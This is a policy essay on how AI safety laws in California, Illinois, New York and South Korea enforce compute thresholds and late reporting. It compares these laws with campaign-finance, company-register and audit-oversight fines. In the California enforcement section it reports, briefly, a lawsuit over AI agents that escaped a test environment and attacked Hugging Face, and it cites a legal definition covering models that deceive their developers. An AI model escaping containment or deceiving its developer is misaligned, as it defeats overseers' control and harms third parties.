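New York, California, Illinois and South Korea all use a threshold of 10^26 operations. In all four places, a developer must calculate its own training compute to find out whether the law applies. None of the three state laws explicitly requires the developer to publish or file that figure. California enforces its law through lawsuits, and Illinois adds a yearly outside audit. South Korea can fine a developer for a missing safety report only after the developer has ignored an order to submit it.

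### California's capped fine

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has the same compute and revenue tests as New York's law. It covers any developer with a model above 10^26 training operations, but the heavier duties and all the fines apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Roughly, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases each new model.

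Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing, so a developer can partly set its own deadline.

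California has no register of developers like New York's. If a company sends no summary, an official can't tell whether it is late, is below the threshold or has made no assessment to summarise.

Only the attorney general can sue over a violation. The penalty depends on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. The maximum does not increase for longer delays or repeat violations.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban doesn't mention training compute. The attorney general could argue that a developer that understates its compute also understates the risk, since lawmakers used compute to identify risky models. That argument is plausible, but a court might not accept it, and the developer has a defence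 if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

This defence doesn't cover missing documents. If a large developer honestly calculates its training compute as 0.98 × 10^26 operations when the true total is 1.05 × 10^26, the state can still seek a fine for the transparency report the developer never published.

An earlier California proposal would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and would have required annual independent audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations, the caps would have been $7 million and $21 million. The caps would have grown with the size of the run, but developers would have had a second reason to understate their compute, because a smaller figure would have meant a smaller fine.

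### Enforcement in California so far

SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, so a company that drafts its framework vaguely gives itself a defence. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

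California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it. But neither IBTimes UK nor CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions SB 53 as a ground for the suit.

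Under the older law, the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach SB 53's cap for a single violation. But Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for breaches of its safety and reporting rules, which may be why he turned to other laws.

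The attack may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law's definition requires death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The lawsuit also gives an idea of how hard it could be to check a compute figure. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence,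 could produce a fuller account of what happened.

SB 53 gives California no right to inspect a developer's records, so an attorney general who doubted a compute figure would have to rely on general subpoena power. He might have to sue before knowing whether the figure was false.

California's lawmakers anticipated part of this problem. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider "external verifiability", so that someone other than the developer can check whether the definitions are met. It must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply. A compute threshold lets developers predict whether they will be covered, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it.

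### What an Illinois auditor has to examine

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in Capitol News Illinois, describes the law's requirement for annual independent audits as the first in the nation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the safety framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

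Much of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches the laws of the other two states. Illinois requires a disclosure statement like New York's, with the same daily fine of $1,000 and caps of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must renew the statement every year, rather than every two years as in New York, and its required contents don't include training compute.

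Only large developers must hire auditors. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large if that is later, they must hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with "this Section". That section requires developers to publish a framework and transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal risk assessments, and avoid false statements about risk. Incident reports and the disclosure statement are covered in other sections, so they fall outside the audit's stated scope. The definition of a frontier model, with its compute threshold, is also in another section.

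The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain the audit's methods and what information the auditor reviewed, but it doesn't have to contain a compute figure.

An auditor might still need a compute figure to check that the developer published a transparency report for every frontier model, because the auditor has to know which models are frontier models. Suppose a developer has one model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations and claims that a second used only 0.8 × 10^26. A careful auditor would ask for the calculation behind the second figure, and the Act grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. A less careful auditor could check only the models on the developer's own list of frontier models.

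The audit doesn't help check a developer's first large model. If the developer in this example had only the second model, it would be below the threshold by its own figures and would not hire an auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification, which is fair for the safety procedures, but the developer's own compute figure still determines whether any verification happens.

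To keep the auditor independent, the Act bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't tie payment to the results. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which has encouraged lenient audits in environmental reporting. The Act doesn't require developers to change auditors after a number of years or give the state a say in the choice. It also doesn't clearly prevent an audit firm from selling other services to the same developer.

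If a developer does not have an audit done, the attorney general can seek the same penalties as for a missing document. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results, but the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who certifies something false.

State officials may never see all of the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for access, the developer can still redact trade secrets, which could easily include a compute figure. The developer must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, so the attorney general could try to obtain it in a lawsuit.

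The Act requires a developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so it is also hard to tell when an audit is late. A developer could hire an auditor in December 2028 and receive the report well into 2029.

Even so, the audit could deter developers more effectively than the higher cap for repeat violations. Suppose the developer in the earlier example saves its $500,000 by not publishing a transparency report. At the same one-in-twenty chance of discovery, a $3 million fine gives an expected penalty of $150,000. If an audit raises that chance to one in two, a $1 million fine gives an expected penalty of $500,000, equal to the gain. An auditor can find this violation just by comparing the model's release date with the report's publication date.

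### South Korea's order before the fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Eichen. Its safety duties for the most advanced models apply at a cumulative 10^26 FLOP. Asia Business Daily reported that threshold when the enforcement decree, which fills in the Act's details, was still a draft. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives the threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, which is a measure of speed, not total compute. A computer that fast would be a million times as powerful as the smallest cluster that the abandoned American rule would have required owners to report.

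A draft notice from the Ministry of Science and ICT added risk-based criteria to the compute test, according to Baker Botts. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that in January 2026 the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. If that was right, nobody yet owed the ministry a safety report.

A developer whose model meets the criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, manage incidents and submit the results to the ministry. These results cover the developer's safety work, but the ministry also needs to know the model's training compute to judge whether a submission is due.

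If the submission never arrives, the ministry can't fine the developer straight away. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, lists three violations that can lead to a fine:

- failing to tell users that a product or service uses generative or "high-impact" AI;
- failing to appoint a required domestic agent;
- failing to obey an order from the ministry to suspend or correct something.

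A missing safety submission is not on the list, so the ministry would first have to issue a correction order and could fine the developer only for ignoring it. Chambers, a legal publisher, also says the fine applies when a company doesn't comply with a corrective order for a violation of the Act.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. A developer that saves $500,000 by withholding its results would lose only 4% of that gain, so the fine would not deter it even if the ministry were certain to discover the violation and impose the maximum. The Act has no criminal penalties.

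In South Korea, the ministry can fine a foreign AI company directly for failing to appoint a local agent, but not for failing to send the safety report that the agent is supposed to handle, which looks like an odd order of priorities. According to Cooley (2026), a foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint an agent if it had total revenue above 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year, has revenue from AI services above 10 billion won, or averages more than a million daily users in South Korea. The agent is responsible for safety reports and for answering the government's questions.

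The ministry's strongest tool is an order to suspend a service that threatens safety. A week's suspension would probably cost a company with many Korean users far more than the fine. But a late report doesn't by itself make a service dangerous, and the maximum fine for ignoring a suspension order is 30 million won, the same as for ignoring a correction order. The ministry could presumably issue a new order and fine the company again.

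South Korea is also delaying enforcement. The US government's International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least one year, starting in 2026, during which the ministry will generally put off fines and fact-finding investigations except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. Postponing fines gives companies time to learn the rules, but the ministry could have continued to investigate without punishing anyone, and so learned which developers were close to the threshold and how they calculated their compute.

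Even after the grace period, tips from outsiders may not lead to an investigation. Asia Business Daily reported that the draft decree let the ministry decline to investigate if it judged that a complaint was made for personal gain. A rival company is one of the few outsiders that might recognise an implausible compute figure, and it would usually have something to gain by reporting it.

### One developer that is late and understates its compute

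Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion releases its first frontier model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, in California, Illinois and South Korea on 1 March 2028. For six months it publishes nothing and doesn't report to the authorities. On 1 September it supplies everything: a transparency report, two quarterly risk summaries, its Illinois disclosure statement and its Korean safety results. It also volunteers a training compute figure of 1.2 × 10^26, which is 60% too low. Assume that South Korea's grace period has ended and that the model meets the other Korean criteria.

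| | Six months' delay | Stating 1.2 × 10^26 | Stating 0.9 × 10^26 and never filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Up to $3 million for three late documents | Up to $1 million, if a court finds the figure misleading about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per missing document, if the state proves that the model passed 10^26 |
| Illinois | Up to $7 million for the same documents, plus $184,000 for the disclosure statement | Up to $3 million, on the same condition | The higher caps and the daily fine, with the same need for proof |
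| South Korea | Nothing, if the results arrive before a correction order | Up to 30 million won, if the ministry can order a correction and the developer ignores it | Up to 30 million won, if the ministry shows that the duty applies and the developer ignores an order |

The total in Illinois is $7 million if the higher cap applies from the second document onwards, or $3 million if it applies only after an earlier judgment. This is as unsettled there as in New York. Courts in both states would probably award much less for documents that eventually arrived. The daily fine is more predictable because the agency only has to count the days, 184 in this case.

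In California, the developer's transparency report was due by the day of release, so publishing it in September doesn't meet the requirement. The developer could argue that it did publish the report, but it has a better argument about the risk summaries if it told the Office of Emergency Services in advance that it would send them once a year.

In South Korea, the developer could wait for a correction order, comply with it and pay no fine. The ministry can also do little with a correction order once a late report has arrived.

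A developer gains almost nothing by understating its training compute as 1.2 × 10^26 instead of 3 × 10^26, because its duties are the same at both levels. An Illinois auditor would have little reason to recalculate the figure. A false figure is worthwhile only if it falls below the threshold, as 0.9 × 10^26 does, and then the developer files nothing for the authorities to check.

Regulators might learn of a violation from an employee. Illinois forbids employers to retaliate against any employee who reports a violation of the Act in good faith. California's special protections cover only staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, though its general whistleblower law covers other employees. An engineer who kept the records of chip use would therefore have more specific protection in Illinois.

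## Late fines that rise with earlier violations in US campaign finance

New York and Illinois allow a higher fine for a later violation, but neither state's law specifies how to count the earlier ones. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign-finance law, has a precise rule for counting them. Campaigns, parties and other political committees must regularly report to the FEC the money they raise and spend. Since July 2000, the FEC has used a published formula to set fines for late reports under its Administrative Fine Program.

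Committees file around 35,000 reports in each two-year election cycle, so there is far more experience with this programme than with any AI law. The programme covers only late and missing reports. The FEC handles false figures through its ordinary enforcement process, which is slower and usually ends in a negotiated settlement.

### The formula

The current formula for late reports, set out in eCFR's *What are the schedules of penalties?*, is

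fine = (*B* + *R* × *d*) × (1 + 0.25 × *n*)

where *B* is a base amount, *R* a daily rate, *d* the number of days late and *n* the number of previous violations. *B* and *R* depend on the "level of activity", which is roughly the money the committee raised plus the money it spent in the period. There are 17 bands. The base runs from $43 to $9,072 and the daily rate from $6 to $362.

A committee that raised $180,000 and spent $120,000 has a level of activity of $300,000. In that band, the base is $2,722 and the daily rate is $362. If the committee files 20 days late and has no previous violations, it owes $2,722 + (20 × $362) = $9,962. If it has two previous violations, *n* is 2 and the fine is 50% higher, at $14,943.

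| Report with $300,000 of activity | First offence | Third offence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days late | $6,342 | $9,513 |
| 20 days late | $9,962 | $14,943 |
| 30 days late | $13,582 | $20,373 |
| More than 30 days late, or never filed | $14,514 | $21,771 |

The FEC treats an ordinary report as not filed once it is more than 30 days late, and the fine stops growing. Under this schedule, a committee that is five weeks late has no further financial reason to hurry.

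The top band starts at $950,000, so fines are small relative to the largest committees' activity. A committee that handled $50 million and filed 30 days late would owe $19,932 for a first offence, or 0.04% of its activity, compared with 4.5% for the committee in the table.

A more serious weakness is that the FEC takes the level of activity from the late report. If the committee in the example stated $90,000 instead of $300,000, its fine for filing 20 days late, as a first offence, would fall from $9,962 to $4,384. California's earlier proposal to tie fines to the cost of compute had the same flaw, and it would be safer to base them on turnover.

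If a committee doesn't file a report, the FEC estimates its level of activity from the average of its earlier reports. The same method would greatly underestimate an AI developer's compute, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows so fast.

Fines are higher shortly before an election, when voters most need the information. Suppose the $300,000 report was due on 15 October 2026, before the general election on 3 November. If it were filed ten days late, the first-offence fine would be $7,701, compared with $6,342 for an ordinary report. From 30 October, four days before the vote, the FEC would treat it as not filed and the fine would be $16,327. An ordinary report filed on 31 October, 16 days late, would bring a fine of $8,514.

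### Which earlier violations count

When the FEC sets a late fine, it counts an earlier violation only if that violation led to a final penalty under the same programme during the current two-year election cycle or the one before. It doesn't count settlements reached through ordinary enforcement or late reports that it hasn't yet dealt with.

The look-back period therefore varies in length. A fine that became final in January 2025 counts for almost four years, until the end of 2028, while one that became final in December 2026 would expire on the same day, after only two years. A fixed period of three years from each fine would be fairer, though the FEC's version is easy to apply. Both are better than New York's law, which has no time limit.

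Counting only final penalties avoids the argument over whether a company can become a repeat offender before anyone has told it it broke the law. But this works only if the agency acts quickly. Suppose the committee in the example files six reports, each 20 days late, before the FEC acts on any of them. If the FEC decides all six together, it could impose six first-offence fines, about $60,000 in total. If each fine had become final before the next report was late, the total would have been about $97,000.

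### Notice, defences and appeal

Before the FEC can fine a committee, at least four of its six commissioners must find "reason to believe" that a report was late or missing. According to the eCFR, the FEC then sends the committee a notice listing the deadline, the filing date, the number of days late, the number of earlier fines and the proposed penalty. The committee has 40 days to pay or challenge the finding.

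A committee can challenge a fine on three grounds: the FEC got a fact wrong, it miscalculated the fine, or the committee used its "best efforts" to file on time. The best-efforts defence applies only if something unforeseeable and outside the committee's control prevented it from filing on time, and it filed within 24 hours of the problem ending. The FEC added this defence in 2007, after a committee challenged its fine in court.

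Severe weather excuses a late report, and so does a failure of the FEC's own computers if the committee asked for technical help. Negligence, a sick treasurer, a slow contractor, a crash of the committee's own software and ignorance of the deadline do not. This list is probably the part of the programme most worth copying, because AI developers can afford good lawyers and a short list of excuses leaves them less to argue about.

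An official who took no part in the original finding reviews the challenge and sends a recommendation to the commissioners, who again need four votes to make a final decision. They can reduce the fine only if the committee shows that the calculation was wrong. The committee then has 30 days to challenge the decision in federal district court, where it can't use arguments it didn't raise with the FEC in time.

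The FEC can pass unpaid fines to the Treasury, which adds a fee of 30% or more and can withhold federal payments (FEC, *Administrative fines* page). Even so, committees had not paid in 978 of the 3,946 cases closed between 2000 and 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Election Commission Administrative Fine Program*, 2023). Many fined committees are small and short of money. The median fine was about $834, which a large AI developer could easily pay and which would not deter it.

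### Whether late filing fell

Before 2000, the FEC handled late reports through the same procedures as other violations, according to its *Administrative Fines* (2000). The new programme made punishment more common. The FEC's *Administrative Fine Program* (2003) reports that the agency closed an average of 205 enforcement cases a year from 1995 to 2000 and 517 in 2001. Later FEC statistics (2026) list 361 administrative fine cases for 2001.

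The evidence on punctuality is encouraging but weaker. In the FEC's *Revisions to Administrative Fines Program Approved* (2003), the share of reports that arrived late fell over three election cycles:

| Election cycle | Reports filed | Filed late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | 35,391 | 7,012 | 20% |
| 1999–2000 | 36,568 | 6,684 | 18% |
| 2001–02 | 34,472 | 5,129 | 15% |

Electronic filing became compulsory for most large committees in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in late reports was due to the fines. In 2002, 9% of electronic quarterly reports were late, compared with 30% of paper ones, but large committees may always have been more punctual. If the fines caused most of the fall, paper filers should have improved too. The FEC gives no separate figures for the two groups in earlier years, so neither possibility can be checked.

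The first results are more useful because they compare the same reports before and after the fines began. According to the FEC's *Administrative Fine Program Having Impact on Filings* (2001), 15.6% of reports were late in the second half of the 2000 cycle, compared with 21.7% for the same periods in 1996. The share of year-end reports filed late fell from 24% in the 1998 cycle to 11%. The number of missing year-end reports rose from 163 to 256, so some committees may have started filing very late instead of late, but the total number of late and missing reports fell by about 41%.

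Some of the improvements that the FEC highlighted are less impressive. It cited a drop of 16 percentage points in the share of September reports filed late, from 26% in 1998 to 10% in 2000, but the share in 1996 was only 8%. The December figures cover only about 50 reports a year.

My reading of the table would be that the fines probably helped, by an amount nobody can separate from electronic filing.

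There is even less evidence that the 25% increase worked. Few committees could have had an earlier fine by the end of 2000, so the initial improvement came mostly from the basic fines or the fear of them.

### Fines without a quorum

The FEC lost its quorum on 1 May 2025, beginning the longest lapse in its history, according to the FEC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). Two commissioners had resigned by then and President Trump had removed a third. Another resignation in October left two commissioners. Every fine needs four votes, so the FEC has been unable to impose fines under the formula since it lost its quorum.

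Committees must still file reports, and staff still collect and publish them. But CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026) reported in October that the FEC had imposed no fines since May 2025. Its backlog of enforcement cases of all kinds rose from 154 to 307 in a year. The FEC also can't approve audits without four members, so it has lost its main check on accuracy as well as its penalty for lateness.

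The lapse has also weakened the repeat-offence rule. A committee that has filed every report late since May 2025 has no new violations counted against it, because no fine has become final. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now runs the Campaign Legal Center, told CBS News that the standstill had led to "more boundary-pushing" by campaigns, but he was speaking about campaign-finance law generally. The late-filing rate for 2025–26 would better show whether the fines matter, but CBS News doesn't give it.

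On 1 December 2026 a Senate committee advanced two nominees to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), who would restore its quorum if the full Senate confirms them. With only four commissioners, every fine would need a unanimous vote. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that nearly a third of the waiting cases are close to the five-year limit for bringing them. After an earlier lapse in its quorum, the agency took a year to clear 60% of a backlog of more than 450 cases, according to Campaigns & Elections' *New FEC Chair*.

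### The British doubling rule

Companies House, the United Kingdom's company register, has a simpler system for late annual accounts. Its *Late filing penalties* lists a fine that rises in four steps.

| Delay | Private company | Public company |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | £150 | £750 |
| 1 to 3 months | £375 | £1,500 |
| 3 to 6 months | £750 | £3,000 |
| More than 6 months | £1,500 | £7,500 |

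In Britain, the fine doubles if a company files late in two successive financial years. A private company that files five weeks late both times would owe £375 and then £750. A company that is late every other year never pays double. The British rule is tougher than the American one on a second offence, since an FEC fine doesn't double until the fifth. But the British fine doesn't rise further if the company keeps filing late after the second year.

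The steps give a company a strong reason to file just before the end of a month and little reason to hurry at other times. A daily rate avoids this, but the calculation is slightly longer.

The penalty is automatic, so it doesn't require four commissioners to agree. Accounts that Companies House rejects don't count as delivered, so a company can't meet the deadline with a defective document. However, Companies House sends the penalty notice only after the accounts arrive, as its *How to avoid a late filing penalty* (2021) explains. For companies that never file, the government relies on other threats, including a separate fine and removal from the register.

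### Watching past offenders more closely

A regulator can also respond to an earlier violation by checking the offender more often. The economist Winston Harrington set out the logic in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) to explain why many American firms seemed to obey pollution rules even though inspectors came rarely and seldom fined the violators they found.

In Harrington's model, the regulator rarely inspects firms in good standing and inspects those on a watch list more often. A firm in good standing that is caught breaking the rules moves to the watch list, and a firm on the list that passes an inspection can move back. The prospect of moving back gives a firm a reason to comply besides avoiding the fine.

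Suppose the regulator checks one in 20 compute reports from developers in good standing and one in five from those on a watch list. A developer caught filing a false report for the first time gets only a warning and goes on the list. The regulator fines a listed developer $1 million if it catches another false report, and returns the developer to good standing if it checks a report and finds it honest. Each false report saves the developer $500,000.

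On the watch list, the expected fine for a false report is 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000, which is less than the saving. A developer that thought only about the current report would lie. One that thinks ahead can choose between two plans:

- It always lies, stays on the watch list and pays an average of $200,000 in fines per report.
- It lies in good standing and is honest on the watch list. On average it files 20 false reports before the regulator catches it and then five honest ones before it gets off the list. The honest reports cost it 5 × $500,000 = $2.5 million in lost savings, or $100,000 per report over the 25.

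The second plan is cheaper, so the regulator gets five honest reports out of 25 with an average of two checks. If it spread those checks evenly over all 25 reports, the expected fine for each false report would be only $80,000 and the developer would always lie.

Twenty of the 25 reports are still false. At four reports a year, the developer would lie for an average of five years before the regulator caught it. The model also assumes a patient developer.

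The economist Mark Raymond showed in 1999 that lenient treatment of first offenders may not be the best policy when the regulator doesn't know how much compliance costs each firm. In a 2004 laboratory experiment by Clark, Friesen and Muller, targeted inspection schemes needed fewer inspections than purely random inspection but produced less compliance.

The model is of little use for enforcing deadlines, since an official sees every missed one. It could help a regulator decide whose figures to check. But if the regulator put only late filers on its watch list, it might list developers who are disorganised but honest, while a dishonest developer could stay off the list by filing on time.

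### Adapting the rules to a dozen developers

Suppose 12 developers each file four compute reports a year, 48 in total. If 15% are late, as in the FEC's 2001–02 figures, the regulator would receive about seven late reports a year, and each developer would be late about once every 20 months. A look-back period of two to four years would usually include one or two earlier violations. If each developer filed only once a year, it would be late about once every seven years, and its previous violation would usually fall outside that period.

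A compute regulator would therefore need to count violations over a longer period, or over a set number of reports, such as the developer's last eight. It would also need to raise the fine by more than 25% for each earlier violation, because few developers would reach a fifth offence. Doubling the fine, as Britain does, is closer to what such a small group requires.

It would be almost impossible to measure whether fines for late compute reports worked. The FEC could observe a fall in the late-filing rate from 20% to 15% across tens of thousands of reports. For a compute regulator, the same fall would mean about seven late reports a year instead of nearly ten, a difference chance alone could easily produce. The regulator would have to judge each case separately, which is feasible with so few.

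Other features, such as a published formula, a short list of excuses and a clear definition of a previous violation, would work as well for a dozen developers as for thousands of committees. The higher pre-election fines could become a larger penalty for reports still missing when training starts or when the model goes on sale. An official should be able to impose the fine without a commission's vote, and the developer should be able to appeal afterwards.

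All of this requires a known due date, which the FEC and Companies House both have and the EU's two-week rule lacks.

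## Late fees and disciplinary referral for officials and audit firms

Most fines for late filing fall on an organisation, but a disciplinary referral puts one person's job, office or licence at risk. US law provides for such referrals when officials fail to disclose their finances. Audit firms file their forms with a regulator that can itself bar them from auditing public companies.

### A $200 fee or a referral

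The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 requires senior federal officials to publish their finances every year. The STOCK Act of 2012 added a requirement to report individual share trades promptly. Members of the House of Representatives must report a trade within 30 days of learning about it and no later than 45 days after it happened, according to the House Ethics Committee's *Financial Disclosure* page. Like the EU's two-week deadline for compute notices, the 30-day limit depends on what the filer knew. The 45-day limit runs from a date on a broker's statement, so an official checking the report can usually prove it was late by looking up that date.

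The U.S. Code's *Failure to file or filing false reports* sets a $200 fee for anyone who files more than 30 days after the deadline, which an ethics office can waive in "extraordinary circumstances". If a member trades on 1 January, the report is due by 15 February at the latest, but the member can file it as late as 17 March without owing the fee. After that, the fee does not increase with further delay.

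Congress reserved the heavier penalties for people who act knowingly and wilfully.

| Conduct | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Filing more than 30 days late | $200, unless the ethics office waives it |
| Knowingly and wilfully failing to file, or leaving out required information | Civil penalty of up to $75,540 and a criminal fine |
| Knowingly and wilfully falsifying information | The same, plus up to one year in prison |

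The statute caps the civil penalty at $50,000, and the eCFR lists the current inflation-adjusted figure. The late fee doesn't rise with inflation because the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees disclosure in the executive branch, decided that it isn't legally a civil penalty.

An ethics committee or agency head with reasonable cause to believe that someone wilfully failed to file a report, or wilfully falsified one, must refer that person's name to the Attorney General. Discipline by the employer is optional. The disclosure law allows "any appropriate personnel or other action" against people who don't file or who misreport, and the executive branch's regulations extend this to people who file late. For members of Congress, their colleagues decide on discipline. According to the House Manual's *Financial Disclosure* section, the disclosure law is part of the House's rules, so the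 House can discipline a member for breaking it.

The number of late reports doesn't trigger a referral to the Attorney General. A member who is late ten times through carelessness owes only fees, though a prosecutor might argue that ten late reports can't all be due to carelessness.

### How often members file late

NOTUS's *House Ethics Chair Michael Guest Violates the STOCK Act*, an August 2026 article, names 31 House members and seven senators who broke the law's disclosure rules in the past year, not counting one member whose office denies it. That is about 7% of Congress, and the share among members who trade shares must be higher. Raw Story's earlier *Five more Republican congressmen botch financial disclosures, some worth multimillions* counted more than 62 violators, mostly late filers, in the 2023–2024 Congress. Journalists compiled both lists, and neither shows how many members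 would have filed late without the fee, but together they make clear that the fee hasn't made lateness rare.

The small size of the fee relative to the trades helps to explain this. Representative Dan Meuser was almost a year late in reporting the sale of $750,000 to $1.5 million of his wife's Nvidia shares, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers’ New Botched Stock Disclosure Scapegoat*. A $200 fee would be less than 0.03% of the sale. Craig Holman of the campaign group Public Citizen told Raw Story that millionaires in Congress "really don't care" about the penalty. He also blamed the ethics committees for not taking enforcement seriously. Raw Story reports that the committees frequently waive the fee.

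The House has tried to charge repeat offenders more. Under the policy in the House Ethics Committee's *FD Statement and PTR Late Fee Waiver Form* (2024), a member pays $200 for a first late transaction report, however many reports were missing. For the second to fourth late reports, the fee is $200 for each month in which the member made a late-reported trade, so late-reported trades in January, April and July would cost $600.

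Late fees can be small even when an official has reported late before. In August 2026 Michael Guest, who chairs the committee that enforces these rules, reported three share sales by a family trust more than six months late. He had been more than eight months late with other sales in 2021. If the committee counted the new report as his second late one, he would still owe only $200, because all three sales took place on the same day. His chief of staff said that Guest intended to pay any fee and saw no need to recuse himself from the committee's decision.

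It is unclear how many members pay late fees. The House Ethics Committee's *Summary of Activities 118th Congress* (2025) has a table that counts items such as disclosure reports and walk-in visitors, but not late fees, waivers or referrals to the Justice Department. In 2023 and 2024, the committee received 9,979 disclosure and transaction reports, opened 29 investigations of all kinds, and received 15 referrals from the House's independent ethics office, which screens complaints but can't punish anyone.

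That office referred Representative Troy Nehls to the committee in late 2023, partly over problems with his disclosures. The investigation was still open when NOTUS published *Four House Members are Violating Federal Ethics Laws With Missing Financial Disclosures* (2025).

The House went much further in the extreme case of Representative George Santos. In 2023 the committee concluded that he had knowingly and wilfully broken the disclosure law, among much else, and referred him to the Justice Department. The House expelled him that December. His case also involved misuse of campaign money, so it is poor evidence of what happens to someone who only hides a share trade.

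The committee reviews members' reports. *Filing Deadlines*, an archived 2012 guidance page from the Committee on Standards of Official Conduct, sets a 60-day limit for checking that a report is on time and appears "substantially accurate and complete". An official can make that check without seeing the member's brokerage account, so a report that leaves out a trade can still look accurate.

Outsiders sometimes find trades that the reviewers miss. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed complaints against seven House members over trades they hadn't disclosed at all. The press tallies mostly count people who eventually reported their trades, so a member who never reports may appear more compliant than one who reports late.

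### An audit regulator that can revoke registration

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a non-profit body that Congress created to oversee the auditors of public companies. It can fine or censure a firm, or revoke the registration the firm needs to audit public companies. It can also bar individuals from working for registered firms.

Audit firms must file Form AP for each public-company audit, naming the partner in charge and any other firms that took part. The form is due within 35 days after the audit report appears in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms must also send the PCAOB an annual report by 30 June and special reports of events such as legal proceedings.

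The PCAOB punishes late forms much more heavily than Congress punishes its own members. Halpern & Associates agreed to a censure and a $20,000 fine for filing one special report about two years late, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Sanctions Audit Firm for Violations Related to Required Reporting*. The firm filed only after the PCAOB pointed out the omission. In December 2025, the PCAOB announced a censure and a $35,000 fine for Beckles & Co. for failing to file Form AP on time for nine audits (PCAOB, 2025). Beckles also filed only after PCAOB staff contacted it.

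One late form cost $20,000 and nine cost less than $4,000 each, so the fines didn't rise in step with the number of violations. JTC Fair Song, a Chinese firm, lost its registration because it refused to cooperate. It had filed participant forms late on several occasions and was late with three annual reports in a row, then refused to give investigators documents. The PCAOB revoked its registration in November 2024, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Sanctions Chinese Public Accounting Firm for Violations of PCAOB Reporting*. The regulator would also have fined the firm $50,000 if it hadn't taken the firm's finances into account.

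An older case ended the same way. Paul Gaynes, a New York accountant, missed two annual reports and then ignored the disciplinary proceedings. He lost his registration and was fined $5,000 (Accounting Today, *PCAOB Drops Firm for Failing to File Annual Report*). These are only a handful of cases, and settlements reflect bargaining as well as guilt, but firms that had fallen behind evidently fared much better if they responded to the regulator.

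The PCAOB can now also deregister a firm that neither files its annual report nor pays its annual fee for two consecutive years, under a rule described in the Federal Register. The rule treats this as a sign that the firm has closed or no longer wants to be registered, so the PCAOB doesn't have to bring a disciplinary case.

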